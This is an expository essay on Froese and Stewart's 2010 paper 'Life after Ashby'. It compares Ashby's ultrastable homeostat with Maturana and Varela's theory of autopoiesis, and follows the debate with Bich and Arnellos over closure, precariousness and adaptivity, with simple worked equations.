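# Froese and Stewart's "Life after Ashby": ultrastability, autopoiesis and biological autonomy

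## Ashby's homeostat, the self-producing cell and the question of the paper

*Life after Ashby: Ultrastability and the Autopoietic Foundations of Biological Autonomy* is a 2010 paper by Tom Froese and John Stewart about what separates a living thing from a machine that adapts. It compares the work of W. Ross Ashby with the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, built an electrical device in the 1940s called the homeostat, which changes its own wiring until it becomes stable. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis in the early 1970s and defined a living thing as a network of processes that makes its own components. Froese and Stewart argue that machines of Ashby's kind fall short of life, and that early autopoietic theory adopted his framework and so inherited its limits.

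The paper appeared in 2010 in *Cybernetics and Human Knowing* (volume 17, number 4, pages 7–50), published by Imprint Academic. Froese and Stewart both worked within the enactive approach, the school begun by Varela and others that grounds mind in the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. Froese came to it through artificial-life research at the University of Sussex, where he and Di Paolo wrote a report concluding that a model from evolutionary robotics failed to meet some of the criteria for an autonomous system. Stewart co-edited the collection *Enaction: Towards a New Paradigm for Cognitive Science*, also published in 2010. The "biological autonomy" of their title is the way an organism produces and maintains itself and so sets its own norms. *Autopoiesis, Biological Autonomy and the Process View of Life* (Meincke 2018) points out that theorists of biological autonomy draw on the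 older concept of autopoiesis, so it matters to them whether that concept is sound.

Two years later, Bich and Arnellos (2012), of the University of the Basque Country, replied in the same journal. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* rejects the claim of inheritance, which it states in a very strong form. On their account, Froese and Stewart treat the two frameworks as coinciding in the theory's early phase, and so end up with an autopoietic system that is fixed and stable until something outside disturbs it. They add that Froese and Stewart themselves acknowledge that self-production has no equivalent in Ashby. Following the dispute requires some detail about Ashby's homeostat and the two quite different meanings the parties give to "organization".

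### How the homeostat works

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, starts from a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames or spit at them, but later it sits at a distance where it is warm and unhurt. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could improve its behaviour in this way with nobody inside to pick the improvements. This is hard to explain because no part of a nervous system is right or wrong on its own. For example, an engine driver who bends his elbow to close the throttle will open it with the same movement from the other side of the cab. Whether a part acts rightly depends on how the parts and the surroundings act on one another. Ashby therefore equated being adapted with being stable, meaning that the variables of the animal and its environment interact so that the whole settles.

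An animal survives only if some of those variables, such as body temperature and blood acidity, stay within limits. Ashby called these essential variables. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues trace the idea from Claude Bernard's constant internal environment to Walter Cannon's homeostasis. Ashby added a proposal about what happens when ordinary regulation fails.

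The homeostat consists of four identical units. Each has a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnet's angle from its central position is the unit's variable. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. A valve converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the deviation. The current passes through coils in the other three units and turns their magnets, and a further coil can feed it back to its own unit. This creates a fast feedback that starts as soon as the operator switches the machine on, in which the magnets' movements alter the currents and the currents move the magnets again.

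Before entering a coil, each current passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much of it gets through. The sixteen connections therefore have thirty-two parameters in total. With some settings the machine is stable, so the magnets move to the centre, and if someone pushes one aside, the joint action of all four brings it back. With other settings the magnets swing away from the centre faster and faster, which Ashby calls a runaway.

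Without its slower feedback, the device is an ordinary feedback system that a person has set up well or badly. To add this feedback, Ashby replaced hand-set controls with a uniselector in each unit, a stepping switch with twenty-five positions, each of which puts a different component value into the circuit. He took the values from a published table of random numbers. A magnet's current is strong enough to close a relay only when the magnet swings out to about 45 degrees. While the relay stays closed, an interrupter moves the switch from one position to the next. Once the magnet has come back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. Four switches with twenty-five positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, the figure Ashby gives.

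The switches step through values taken from a random table, with nothing in the circuit steering them toward a good combination, and stop when the machine happens to be stable. In lecture slides on the subject, Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) calls this arrangement a double feedback. One loop couples the organism to its surroundings through sensing and movement, and a second, outer loop runs from the essential variables to the parameters that govern the first. He notes that how the outer loop works depends on the system, and that Ashby's sudden steps are only one possibility.

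Ashby tested the machine by sabotaging it. In the simplest trial, he fed a single unit's output back into itself through one switch, then reversed the polarity of the connection by hand. The magnet swung past the critical angle, the switch moved, and the first new value happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable positions before the fourth restored stability. In a trial with two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the switch. At first, pushing magnet 2 up sent magnet 1 up. When he reversed the connection he controlled, both magnets became unstable and the switch stepped once. Pushing magnet 2 up now sent magnet 1 down, because the random step had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 and so cancelled Ashby's reversal.

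Ashby uses an automatic pilot to show what the homeostat adds to ordinary regulation. An autopilot correctly connected to the ailerons levels a rolling aeroplane, and a homeostat in its place would do much the same. If the ailerons are connected the wrong way round, the autopilot keeps increasing the roll. The homeostat also increases it at first, but when the deviation grows large enough, its switches start to move, and it levels the plane once they reach a suitable setting. One could therefore even connect it at random. Ashby also reckoned that the builder of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables must set at least a thousand parameters correctly to make it stable, whereas an ultrastable system of that size needs a specification of about six items.

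Ashby calls systems of this kind "ultrastable". For each setting of the switches, a field is the set of paths that the main variables would follow from every possible starting point. A critical state is one at which a switch moves. An ultrastable system rejects fields that lead it to a critical state and retains those that do not. Where the critical states surround a region, as the 45-degree limits surround the centre, the retained fields are the ones that are stable inside it. Ashby admits that this is not quite rigorous, since one can devise odd fields whose paths neither settle nor reach the boundary. Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Ultrastability* stresses that the changes come "in steps or jumps" and places the result at a higher logical level than plain stability.

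Ashby set the homeostat's limits and supplied its parts. He fixed the angle at which the relay closes, chose the table of values for the switches, and provided the magnets, coils, valves and troughs, along with the electricity that drives them. Running the homeostat changes the connections among these parts but not the parts themselves. In the later commentary *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, Froese agreed with Stefano Franchi that the machine is a good thought experiment about heteronomy, the condition of being governed from outside, though Froese rejects heteronomy as a theory of life.

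### A simplified example with two variables

Two equations are enough to show the switch at work. They are a simplification: the real machine has four variables and many more settings. Let x and y be the deviations of two magnets from the centre, and let them obey

dx/dt = −x + 2y
dy/dt = 2x − y

The terms −x in the first line and −y in the second pull each magnet back toward the centre. The terms with a 2 are the coupling, through which each magnet pulls the other in its own direction. The eigenvalues of the system are the rates at which its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink. They solve (−1 − λ)² − 4 = 0, which gives λ = 1 and λ = −3. Motions in which the magnets lean the same way have the positive eigenvalue and grow like eᵗ, while those in which they lean opposite ways have the negative one and die out. Almost any disturbance contains a little of the growing pattern, so the state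 eventually moves further and further from the centre. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, it reaches a distance of 1 from the centre after about 2.65 units of time, with x and y both near 0.71.

Suppose that a distance of 1 is the limit, and that crossing it trips a switch which changes the second equation to

dy/dt = −2x − y

The condition becomes (−1 − λ)² + 4 = 0, so the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i. The imaginary part makes the state circle the centre, and the negative real part makes the circles shrink. Its distance from the centre falls as e⁻ᵗ, to about 0.05 after three more units of time, and the switch does not move again.

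Only one sign changed. With coupling strengths a and b in place of the two 2s, the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab), and the system is stable whenever ab is less than 1. That explains the trial with two units. Reversing one connection by hand makes ab large and positive, and when the switch reverses the other connection, ab becomes negative again. A weaker coupling, such as a = 2 and b = 0.4, would also make the system stable, so the search can stop at any of a range of values.

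A good setting is easier to keep in the example than in the homeostat, which limits each magnet separately. With separate limits of 1 on x and on y, the first system would leave the permitted square near the corner where both equal 1, and after the switch x would climb to about 1.08 before turning back. A relay still closed at that moment could discard a good setting. Ashby draws a case like this, in which the field has a stable resting point but the path from the system's present position leads further out, so another step follows. The setting the machine keeps therefore depends on its position when the setting changes as well as on the wiring.

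### Machine and organization in Ashby's sense

Ten years after the book, Ashby gave these ideas their most general form in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). A machine, in the wording that Bich and Arnellos quote, is anything whose internal state, together with the state of its surroundings, "defines uniquely the next state". This definition doesn't mention physical parts such as magnets and valves, so an economy or a table of numbers would qualify, provided that each state fixes its successor. One specifies a machine by listing the set S of its possible states. Its organization is then the mapping f of S into S, the rule that assigns to every state the next one. Organization, Ashby writes, requires "conditionality between parts and regularity of behavior".

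Under this definition, the homeostat follows the same rule before, during and after a runaway, even though it seems to reorganize itself. Its full state consists of eight quantities, the four magnet angles and the four switch positions, which together determine what happens next. The machine seems to change how it behaves only to someone who watches the magnets and ignores the switches. Ashby had used this point in *Design for a Brain* to reconcile the view that organisms are strictly determinate with the view that they change spontaneously. People who hold the first view are talking about all the variables, while those who hold the second are talking about the ones they can see.

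In 1962 Ashby went further and denied that anything organizes itself in the strict sense. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out his argument. If a system's rule seems to vary with its state, the true rule is a larger one that already includes the variation and does not change. If the rule varies with an outside input, the system has not organized itself, and counting the source of the input as part of the system only leads back to the first case. The notebook's author doubts that most people mean this by self-organization, which seems fair. But the argument shows how broadly Ashby used the word "organization". If it means the complete rule by which a system's states follow one another, it cannot change while the system remains the same system.

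### Autopoiesis, organization and structure

Like Ashby, Maturana and Varela described living things as machines and gave priority to organization, but they defined "machine" differently, a difference that the shared vocabulary can obscure. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine*, Ashby's definition is "a set of states closed under a mapping", and Maturana and Varela's is "a unity in the physical space, defined by its organization". The second definition concerns what makes something one thing, and of what kind, and includes no states or rule for how one state follows another.

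In Maturana and Varela's 1973 definition, which Bich and Arnellos quote in full, an autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components must continuously regenerate the network that produced them by acting on one another. They must also make the network a concrete unity in space by marking out the region in which it exists.

A living cell is the standard example. Its enzymes speed up chemical reactions, some of which yield the lipids that assemble into the cell's membrane, while others yield new enzymes to replace those that have broken down. The membrane keeps enzymes and raw materials close enough together for the reactions to go on. If it bursts, the contents scatter, the reactions stop, and nothing makes new membrane. The cell meets the first condition because the network of reactions produces the membrane and the enzymes and also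 depends on them. It meets the second because the membrane gives it an edge. The second condition was distinctive, because Jean Piaget and the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had described similar circles of production but, as Bich and Arnellos note, without the same emphasis on making a physical boundary.

"Production" has to be taken literally. A car factory is a network of processes that produces things, but the cars do not build the factory. A crystal keeps its form because its components stay in place, whereas a cell's components are continually replaced. The cell's network makes them, uses some to build others, and breaks some down for energy. Matter and energy must therefore keep flowing through the cell. Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, already describes a metabolism that releases the energy needed to build proteins and nucleic acids from smaller molecules. It is the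 organization of production that is circular, since, in his phrase, "the product of their functioning is the very same organization that produces them".

Because a cell's molecules keep changing, something else must make it the same cell from one day to the next. To explain this, Maturana and Varela distinguish organization from structure. Organization is the set of relations that make a system the kind of system it is, which for a living thing are the circular relations of production just described. Structure is the actual components and relations that realize the organization at a given time. A bacterium and an amoeba have very different structures but share the autopoietic organization. A single cell can also change its structure, by swapping one lipid for another or speeding up one reaction and slowing down the next, while keeping its organization. If it loses that organization, it is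 no longer a living cell, even if most of its molecules remain. Maturana holds that evolution may change how the circular organization is maintained but cannot eliminate it.

The terms took a few years to settle, which can confuse readers of the original texts. In a 1972 paper Varela and Maturana used "structure" for what they later called organization, and "instance" for what they later called structure.

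Ashby means something different by "organization" than Maturana and Varela do. If the state of a cell is its list of chemical concentrations, and one reaction permanently doubles in speed, each state now has a different successor. The mapping f has therefore changed, and with it the organization in Ashby's sense. For Maturana and Varela, the cell's structure has changed, but its organization stays the same as long as the circle of production holds. The two theories also differ over what must stay constant. Ashby's organism keeps quantities such as temperature within limits, while Maturana's keeps its own organization constant, though he calls it a "homeostatic system" for doing so.

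The 1973 definition does not mention that the processes in a cell would run down without the whole they help to sustain, or that an organism may regulate itself when it comes near the limits of its viability. Later enactive writers named these conditions precariousness and adaptivity. Froese, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *From autopoiesis to self-optimization*, regard them as "hidden complexity" in the original conception, which the enactive approach has since spelled out. Whether that conception contained them all along, or a framework borrowed from Ashby had kept them out, depends on the early texts. One of these, Maturana's *Biology of Cognition*, appeared as a report of the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which Ashby gave as his address in a paper of the same year, Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*.

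## Whether early autopoietic theory kept Ashby's framework

The dispute is over a few passages that Maturana and Varela wrote between 1970 and 1973. Froese and Stewart read them as signs that the two biologists adopted Ashby's way of thinking along with some of his words. Bich and Arnellos, who want to refute the 2010 paper, go through the same passages with page references to it. They object that Froese and Stewart attribute Ashby's whole framework to autopoietic theory based on a few similar terms and a couple of quotations.

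Bich and Arnellos concede that the early theory is too abstract and leaves adaptive behaviour, thermodynamics and the instability of living matter largely undeveloped. They therefore agree with Froese and Stewart on much of what is missing. Froese and Stewart blame the framework, but Bich and Arnellos think it could accommodate these topics and nobody had yet worked them out.

### Ashby's words in the early texts

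Ashby opened his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by saying that a machine's materiality is irrelevant. Varela and Maturana repeated the word "materiality" in 1972, citing Ashby and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics. Froese and Stewart base part of their argument on this borrowing. Taken literally, the claim that materiality is irrelevant would mean that magnets and valves could support life as well as molecules do.

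Bich and Arnellos answer with a sentence from 1973, in which Maturana and Varela treat as irrelevant only the properties "other than those participating in the interactions and transformations which constitute the system". An enzyme's ability to speed up a reaction matters, for instance, because the cell's production depends on it. A different molecule with the same ability would work as well, so a cell's parts could be different as long as they had the properties its production needs. The 1972 paper describes a living system's organization and its material components as complementary, with neither reducible to the other.

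This reply shows that the early theory did not ignore matter, but it does less to separate the theory from Ashby, who could have accepted the same qualification. A valve matters in the homeostat only for how it turns voltage into current, so a transistor could replace it. Ashby's scheme has no place for the further requirement that the parts make one another, but that requirement comes from the definition of autopoiesis, not from this reply. The word "irrelevant" is decent evidence that Maturana and Varela learned from Ashby how to abstract from materials, but not that they arrived at the same abstraction.

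The mention of ultrastability is weaker evidence. It occurs in *Biology of Cognition*, in Maturana's description of the nervous system. As Bich and Arnellos point out, the neurons in that passage act on one another but do not produce one another. They accuse Froese and Stewart of deriving an account of the organism from Maturana's account of one of its subsystems, when Maturana starts from the organism and treats the nervous system as something it generates.

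Maturana's history of his ideas makes that separation less clear. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) reprinted the essays of 1970 and 1973, with an introduction by Maturana on how they came about. At the University of Chile in the 1960s he had two unconnected problems. His medical students kept asking what had stayed the same in living things since life began, and he had no answer that satisfied him. In his laboratory work on colour vision, he could not explain the colours people see by mapping the coloured world onto the activity of the nervous system. He and his colleagues made progress when they compared activity in the retina with reported colour experience instead of with the physical stimulus. This required them to treat the nervous system as a closed network, whose activity the outside world triggers but does not determine.

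While preparing a talk for a symposium in Chicago in March 1969, Maturana decided that his two problems, how perception works and how living things are organized, concerned the same phenomenon. If so, what he wrote about the nervous system is closer to his theory of life than Bich and Arnellos suggest. The same history also gives the idea of closure a source in vision research, which weakens the case that it came from Ashby.

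*Biology of Cognition* comes closest to Ashby where it calls a living thing a homeostatic system with "its own organization as the variable that it maintains constant". Bich and Arnellos consider "homeostatic" an unfortunate choice of word, and argue that this constancy belongs to a different logical order from a steady temperature. They are right, because the two are maintained in different ways. Temperature has a value on a scale, so a device can respond when the value goes too far, as the homeostat's relay responds to a strong current. Organization in Maturana's sense has no such value, and no part of a cell measures how circular its production is and then corrects it. Production stays circular for as long as each process supplies what the others need.

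The reply has a drawback, however, because an organization is either present or gone, whereas a temperature can be close to its limit or far from it. Bich and Arnellos themselves mention later theorists who tried to make up for the "all-or-nothing" nature of autopoiesis.

In 1973 Maturana and Varela wrote that an organization can stay constant by being static, by keeping its components constant, or by keeping certain relations constant among components that are always changing. They put living things in the last group. According to Bich and Arnellos, Froese and Stewart think this passage contradicts autopoietic theory's commitment to Ashby. But there is a contradiction only if the theory had that commitment, so the passage cannot show that it did. If anything, the passage is evidence against the commitment, since it shows that Maturana and Varela already clearly distinguished a static thing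 from a continually renewed one.

Froese and Stewart also see a shared method. Ashby explained adaptation by building something that adapts, and they think the distinction between organization and structure commits autopoietic theory to explaining life in a similar way. Bich and Arnellos reply that Ashby's model has to reproduce a behaviour, or a sequence of states, whereas a model of autopoiesis has to reproduce the process that produces the living unity, from which the behaviour then follows. For example, an incubator keeps eggs as warm as a hen does, but it produces the heat differently.

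The contrast in method is real but overdrawn, and Froese and Stewart have a better case here than their critics allow. Ashby wanted to find the mechanism behind the improvement in the behaviour of the kitten by the fire, not merely to imitate the kitten. Maturana recalls in the 1980 introduction that he was looking for a system that would operate "in a manner indistinguishable from the operation of living systems", which could almost be Ashby's own test. Unlike Ashby, he also required the description to use only "neighborhood relations", the ways in which components act on one another through their own properties. Varela and his colleagues also published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974.

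### Weiss, Piaget and Rosen as alternative ancestors

Bich and Arnellos place the early theory's emphasis on organization in a biological tradition that goes back to Claude Bernard, which would give it a source other than Ashby. They single out three twentieth-century figures.

Paul Weiss, an embryologist, asked in 1963 why a cell is more than a "random bag of compounds". The bag and the cell could contain the same molecules, so the difference must lie in how the molecules work together. He argued that every activity in a cell has to contribute to the "maintenance and operation" of all the others. Bich and Arnellos emphasize the word "maintenance". They say Ashby's theory covers how a system operates, but not how its parts come to exist and persist.

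Weiss later offered a formula for what makes a collection of parts a system:

V_S ≪ V_A + V_B + … + V_N

Here V_S is the variance of the whole, a measure of how much it fluctuates, and the other terms are the variances of the parts. The whole is much steadier than its parts because their fluctuations compensate for one another. A thermostat can produce the same effect. Suppose a heater's output and a room's heat loss each have a variance of 1, and the thermostat makes them rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The net heat flow into the room then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, a tenth of the sum of the two parts' variances. The formula therefore fits Ashby's machines as well as cells, and Weiss differs from Ashby only in his point about maintenance.

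Jean Piaget, better known for his work on child development, comes nearest to autopoiesis in Bich and Arnellos's view. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had described organisms as open systems, through which matter and energy flow. Piaget objected in 1967 that openness alone does not explain why there is a system at all. He proposed this scheme:

(A × A′) → (B × B′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

The plain letters are elements of the organism, the primed letters are what it needs from its surroundings to maintain them, and each multiplication sign is an interaction between the two. Every step is open to the environment, but the steps form a circle, so the organism keeps rebuilding its own elements.

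The third figure is Robert Rosen. His model of metabolism, in simplified form, has a function f that turns raw materials into products, and a second function that takes those products and yields f again. In Ashby's scheme, by contrast, nothing produces the mapping f that takes each state to the next. Bich and Arnellos use this difference to restate their main contrast, that a relation between states stays constant in Ashby, while in autopoiesis the constant is a relation between the operators that transform things.

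These comparisons explain autopoiesis better than a comparison with the homeostat does, but they are weaker as an account of its history. Bich and Arnellos recommend them even where nobody can identify a direct derivation. Froese and Stewart's claim is about derivation, and Varela and Maturana cite Ashby by name.

Rubin and colleagues place Ashby in a broader history, in which several research programmes gradually converged on the problem of organizational closure. They count his notion of "closure to information" among the related ideas, along with those of Piaget, Rosen, and Maturana and Varela. They also trace a line from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which modelled neurons as logical devices and helped to launch cybernetics, to *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a 1959 paper that Maturana wrote with both men and Jerome Lettvin. Maturana could therefore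 have acquired a cybernetic outlook from sources other than Ashby.

### The Ashbyan and the Kantian reading

Froese and Stewart contrast the Ashbyan reading of autopoiesis with a second one, which they associate with Varela and trace to Kant's *Critique of Judgment*. Kant describes an organism as a "natural purpose" whose parts produce one another and so produce the whole. We think of each part as existing through the others and, like an instrument, for the sake of the others and the whole. A watch meets only some of these conditions, because each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another and a broken watch does not replace its parts.

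Kant's idea of natural purposes plainly resembles autopoiesis, and Varela came to embrace the resemblance. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) present their article as a reformulation of the old question of natural purposes, combining the autopoietic account of the organism with the work of Hans Jonas, the central figure in philosophy's return to that question. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a study of present-day theories of biological organization, notes that "organisation" and "self-organisation" are both Kant's expressions.

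The two readings differ over purpose. Maturana writes in the 1980 introduction that attempts to characterize living systems by purpose or function were "doomed to fail", because these notions always relate a thing to something else and so cannot capture what makes it autonomous. The 1973 essay has a chapter on why biology can dispense with purpose. On this question the early theory is much closer to Ashby, who explained apparently purposeful behaviour by stability, than to Kant or Jonas.

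Bich and Arnellos conclude that the division between an Ashbyan and a Kantian reading should be dropped, because they think the early theory was never Ashbyan and is compatible with Kant. But they say in a note that they address only causation, not purpose or normativity. Even if they are right about causation, the disagreement about purpose remains.

### Whether a whole can act on its parts

The question about causation is whether an organism as a whole can affect its parts. Philosophers call this downward causation. The reflexive kind, in which a whole acts on the parts that make it up at that moment, is especially controversial because, if the parts already determine what the whole does, the whole seems to have no causal influence of its own. Froese and Stewart hold that Varela's interpretation of autopoiesis involves reciprocal causation between whole and parts, and they ask whether Maturana's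 framework allows for it.

Maturana wrote in 1981 that the unity of an autopoietic system results from its components acting on their neighbours, and is "in no way the result of relations or interactions that imply the whole". Varela, by contrast, wrote in 1997 of a "reciprocal causality" between local rules and global properties. His example was a simulated cell on a grid, whose components react according to local rules and form a boundary. The boundary changes how the components diffuse and so which reactions can take place. He thought this did much to dissolve the old opposition between mechanism and vitalism, the doctrine that life requires some special principle.

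Bich and Arnellos try to reconcile the two by asking what "the whole" means. If it means the organism as a single unit in its environment, then the unit and its molecules belong to different levels of description, and it is a category mistake to say that one acts on the other. If it means the configuration of all the parts, the influence of the whole is redundant, because a description of each part as a component already includes its relations to the others.

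They argue that Varela's example involves neither of these. His "global" term is the membrane, which affects molecules that are not part of it. This is one structure in the cell acting on others, which Maturana could accept. They read Kant in a similar way, so that parts depend on the whole only in the sense that they need the rest of the network to exist, and the whole is not a further cause.

This repair of the theory works well. A membrane keeps an enzyme inside the cell through ordinary collisions between molecules, without any extra force from the cell as a whole. An explanation of why the membrane exists has to describe the network that keeps making it, but a fact can be necessary to an explanation without being an additional cause.

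It is less convincing as an account of what Maturana and Varela believed. Bich and Arnellos report that in 2002 Maturana took Kant to mean that the parts exist for the whole and the whole for the parts, which implies reciprocal causation. Froese and Stewart read Kant in much the same way. Maturana's and Varela's positions may be compatible once restated, but the two men described their theory differently. The foreword to the 1980 book already refers readers to a separate book for Varela's views on their joint essay.

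### Maturana's response and a defence of the cybernetic inheritance

Maturana replied to Froese and Stewart in the journal that had published their paper, with *Ultrastability ... Autopoiesis?* (2011), and they answered him in 2012. Despite their objections, Bich and Arnellos credit the 2010 paper with helping Maturana clarify his own position and his relations with Varela, a process that had begun about a decade earlier.

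The philosopher Mario Villalobos sees autopoietic theory's closeness to Ashby as a strength. In *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind* (2014), he calls Ashby and Maturana his "allies" in a programme of strict naturalism. He argues that science does not explain rivers and stars by purposes, norms or agency, so it should not explain organisms by them either. His bibliography lists Maturana's response to Froese and Stewart's paper, but not the paper itself.

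Villalobos argues that Ashby and Maturana share more than vocabulary. Both are determinists: Ashby builds determinism into his definition of a machine, and Maturana holds that a system's structure determines every change it undergoes. Both also treat adaptation as something that living and non-living things have in common. Maturana says it is "not peculiar to living systems", and by his definition even a chair is adapted as long as it undergoes changes and remains a chair. Villalobos uses an illustration from Ashby to explain why organisms seem different. A pendulum pushed to either side always swings back toward the centre, and a medieval observer might have said that it seeks the centre. An organism is a far more complicated stable system, so it is more tempting to credit it with goals, but on this view its goals are no more real than the pendulum's.

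Villalobos warns that he has made the two thinkers look more alike than they are, and he names autopoiesis as the one feature on his list that seems exclusive to living things. The affinity he describes does not prove that Maturana got his determinism from Ashby, but it supports Froese and Stewart better than the scattered borrowings do, and none of the replies about particular passages addresses it. Whether the affinity is a fault depends on whether organisms really have purposes of their own. Villalobos says that anyone who follows Jonas in seeing organisms as free agents needs to give up determinism.

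A debt to Ashby need not have brought the limits that Froese and Stewart attribute to it, if either of two other papers is right. In a 2013 exchange on the homeostat, *Interpreting Ashby* traced the view of life as governed from outside to the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, and found that the first edition could be read as compatible with autonomy and autopoiesis. *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013) denied any basic conflict between Ashby and later work in the tradition.

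Both sides accept that the early texts cite Ashby on materiality, apply "ultrastability" to the nervous system and call the organism homeostatic. They also accept that self-production has no counterpart in Ashby, so the two frameworks were never the same. It can still be said that early autopoietic theory shared Ashby's abstract, determinist style of explanation, which made no use of purpose. It remains open whether that style prevented Maturana and Varela from dealing with decay and adaptive behaviour, or whether they had not yet addressed them. In 2023, Froese and colleagues wrote of complexity "hidden" in the original conception, which is closer to the second view, the one Bich and Arnellos had defended against Froese and Stewart.

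## Whether regaining stability is enough for life

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist and fellow cybernetician, called the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. Its magnets settle at the centre and stay there until someone pushes one or tampers with the wiring. The historian Andrew Pickering, quoted by Bich and Arnellos, contrasts it with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's simulated networks, which keep cycling whether or not anything disturbs them. Critics call the homeostat passive because it acts only in response to a disturbance and stops once it has dealt with the disturbance, whereas a living thing is always doing something.

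The simplified two-magnet system confirms this. When x and y are both zero, their rates of change are also zero, so the state stays at the centre for ever. This is true even with the unstable wiring, which has no effect until something moves a magnet.

Ashby held that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium, so he did not think of rest as a defect. His dull examples were a hanging pendulum, a run-down watch and a cube lying on one face. What makes other cases interesting, he said, is "simply the scale of the events". Nave (2022) quotes these remarks in *Every body's gotta eat*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, and objects that if agency is only a matter of returning to a stable state, then either everything has it or nothing does.

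Bich and Arnellos extend the criticism to Ashby's theory of regulation. His principle of requisite variety requires a regulator to have at least as many possible states as whatever it has to cope with. They object that such a regulator exists to block disturbances, whereas an organism builds itself from what it takes in and so cannot treat the outside world as a mere disturbance. They also call the scheme rigid because a new kind of disturbance would upset it. That seems unfair as a criticism of the homeostat, which recovered when Ashby reversed its connections even though it had no response prepared. Pickering makes a better complaint, that Ashby's early machines could not create anything new. The homeostat can only move among the switch settings that Ashby gave it, whereas a cell that makes a new enzyme makes a new reaction possible.

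### The robot that repairs itself

Froese and Stewart illustrate the problem with a robot that repairs itself when something damages it. Bich and Arnellos, who report the example to reject it, say it represents an autopoietic system that is stable by default and purely reactive. Each repair restores the relations between the robot's parts and so preserves its organization. Between accidents, the robot does nothing to keep itself in existence. If preserving an organization were enough for autopoiesis, the robot would be autopoietic, and autopoiesis would not explain why living things are active.

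Bich and Arnellos reply that the robot is not autopoietic. Its damage comes from outside, whereas a cell's molecules degrade on their own, and the cell remakes them whether or not anything disturbs it.

They are right about the robot, but their reply relies on decay, which the 1973 definition leaves out. Bich and Arnellos derive decay from chemistry, arguing that only molecules, or components with the same relational properties, could form an autopoietic system. So a cell is restless partly because of what it is made of, and this will be hard to explain with a theory that includes little about materials. Froese and Stewart could accept this much.

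The robot also helps separate two kinds of closure. A system has operational closure if the results of its operations feed back into it. Nave explains that the idea comes from algebra, where a set is closed under an operation if applying it to members of the set always gives another member. Adding two whole numbers, for example, always gives another whole number. The homeostat is operationally closed, since each magnet's movement changes the currents that move the magnets. The robot is too, if its repairs keep it able to make further repairs.

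Organizational closure, as Bich and Arnellos use the term, is more demanding than operational closure, because processes inside the system must also produce every component. A cell's own reactions produce its enzymes, but a valve in the homeostat comes from a factory, and the robot's new arm presumably comes from a store of spare parts. Bich and Arnellos object that Froese and Stewart use operational closure, which suits Maturana's account of the nervous system, and so miss the kind that defines the organism. Both sides nevertheless agree that Ashby's machines do not produce themselves. Nave accepts that there are two kinds of closure but doubts that Maturana and Varela consistently used these names for them.

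### Precariousness

Operational closure is easy to achieve. Di Paolo (2009), in *Extended Life*, gives the example of Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells whose states change according to fixed rules. A pattern of activity in the ring can sustain itself, which makes the pattern operationally closed under a suitable interpretation. But the rules that produce the pattern do not depend on it and would remain if it vanished.

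Di Paolo therefore adds a condition, precariousness. In a precarious system, each process would run down if it were isolated from the rest, even if the physical situation were otherwise the same. The processes depend on one another to continue, whereas in Bittorio the pattern depends on rules that would hold without it.

Two more equations show the difference from the homeostat. Let A and B be the amounts of two kinds of molecule, each of which helps to make the other while both decay:

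dA/dt = pB − kA
dB/dt = pA − kB

Here p is the rate of production and k the rate of decay. The system is much simpler than a cell and, because it has no membrane, does not meet the full definition of autopoiesis. Suppose that p and k are both 1 and that there are 100 units of each molecule. The amounts do not change, so the system looks as still as a homeostat with its magnets at the centre, but in every unit of time it makes and loses 100 units of A. If someone removes B and keeps it out, half of A is gone after about 0.69 units of time. By contrast, a homeostat unit keeps its magnet, coils and valve when someone disconnects it from the other three.

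Bich and Arnellos say that the original definition of autopoiesis already covers precarious systems. It does allow for them, and precariousness follows for anything made of molecules. Di Paolo's addition makes the condition explicit, so a self-sustaining pattern in a simulation no longer qualifies just because its operations form a loop. He also concludes, contrary to Ashby's remark about materiality, that a description that abstracts from a system's material cannot capture precariousness, which consists in the material's failure to last.

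### Adaptivity

Precariousness explains why a living thing has to keep working, but not why it would work harder or differently when it is in danger. In the two equations, if something destroys half the supply of each kind of molecule, 50 units of each remain and the amounts stay there, because production has fallen along with decay. If warmth then raises k to 1.1, the amounts halve about every 6.9 units of time, and nothing in the system counteracts the decline.

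Di Paolo argues that bare autopoiesis allows this kind of helplessness. A system with no means of compensating might be in a place where nothing interferes with its self-production. It would be fragile and perhaps short-lived, but still autopoietic. Varela liked the example of bacteria that swim toward higher concentrations of sugar, and he described threats to an organism as major or minor "breakdowns" in autopoiesis. Di Paolo objects that autopoiesis does not come in degrees, so it cannot partly break down, and that a system can produce itself without trying to improve its conditions.

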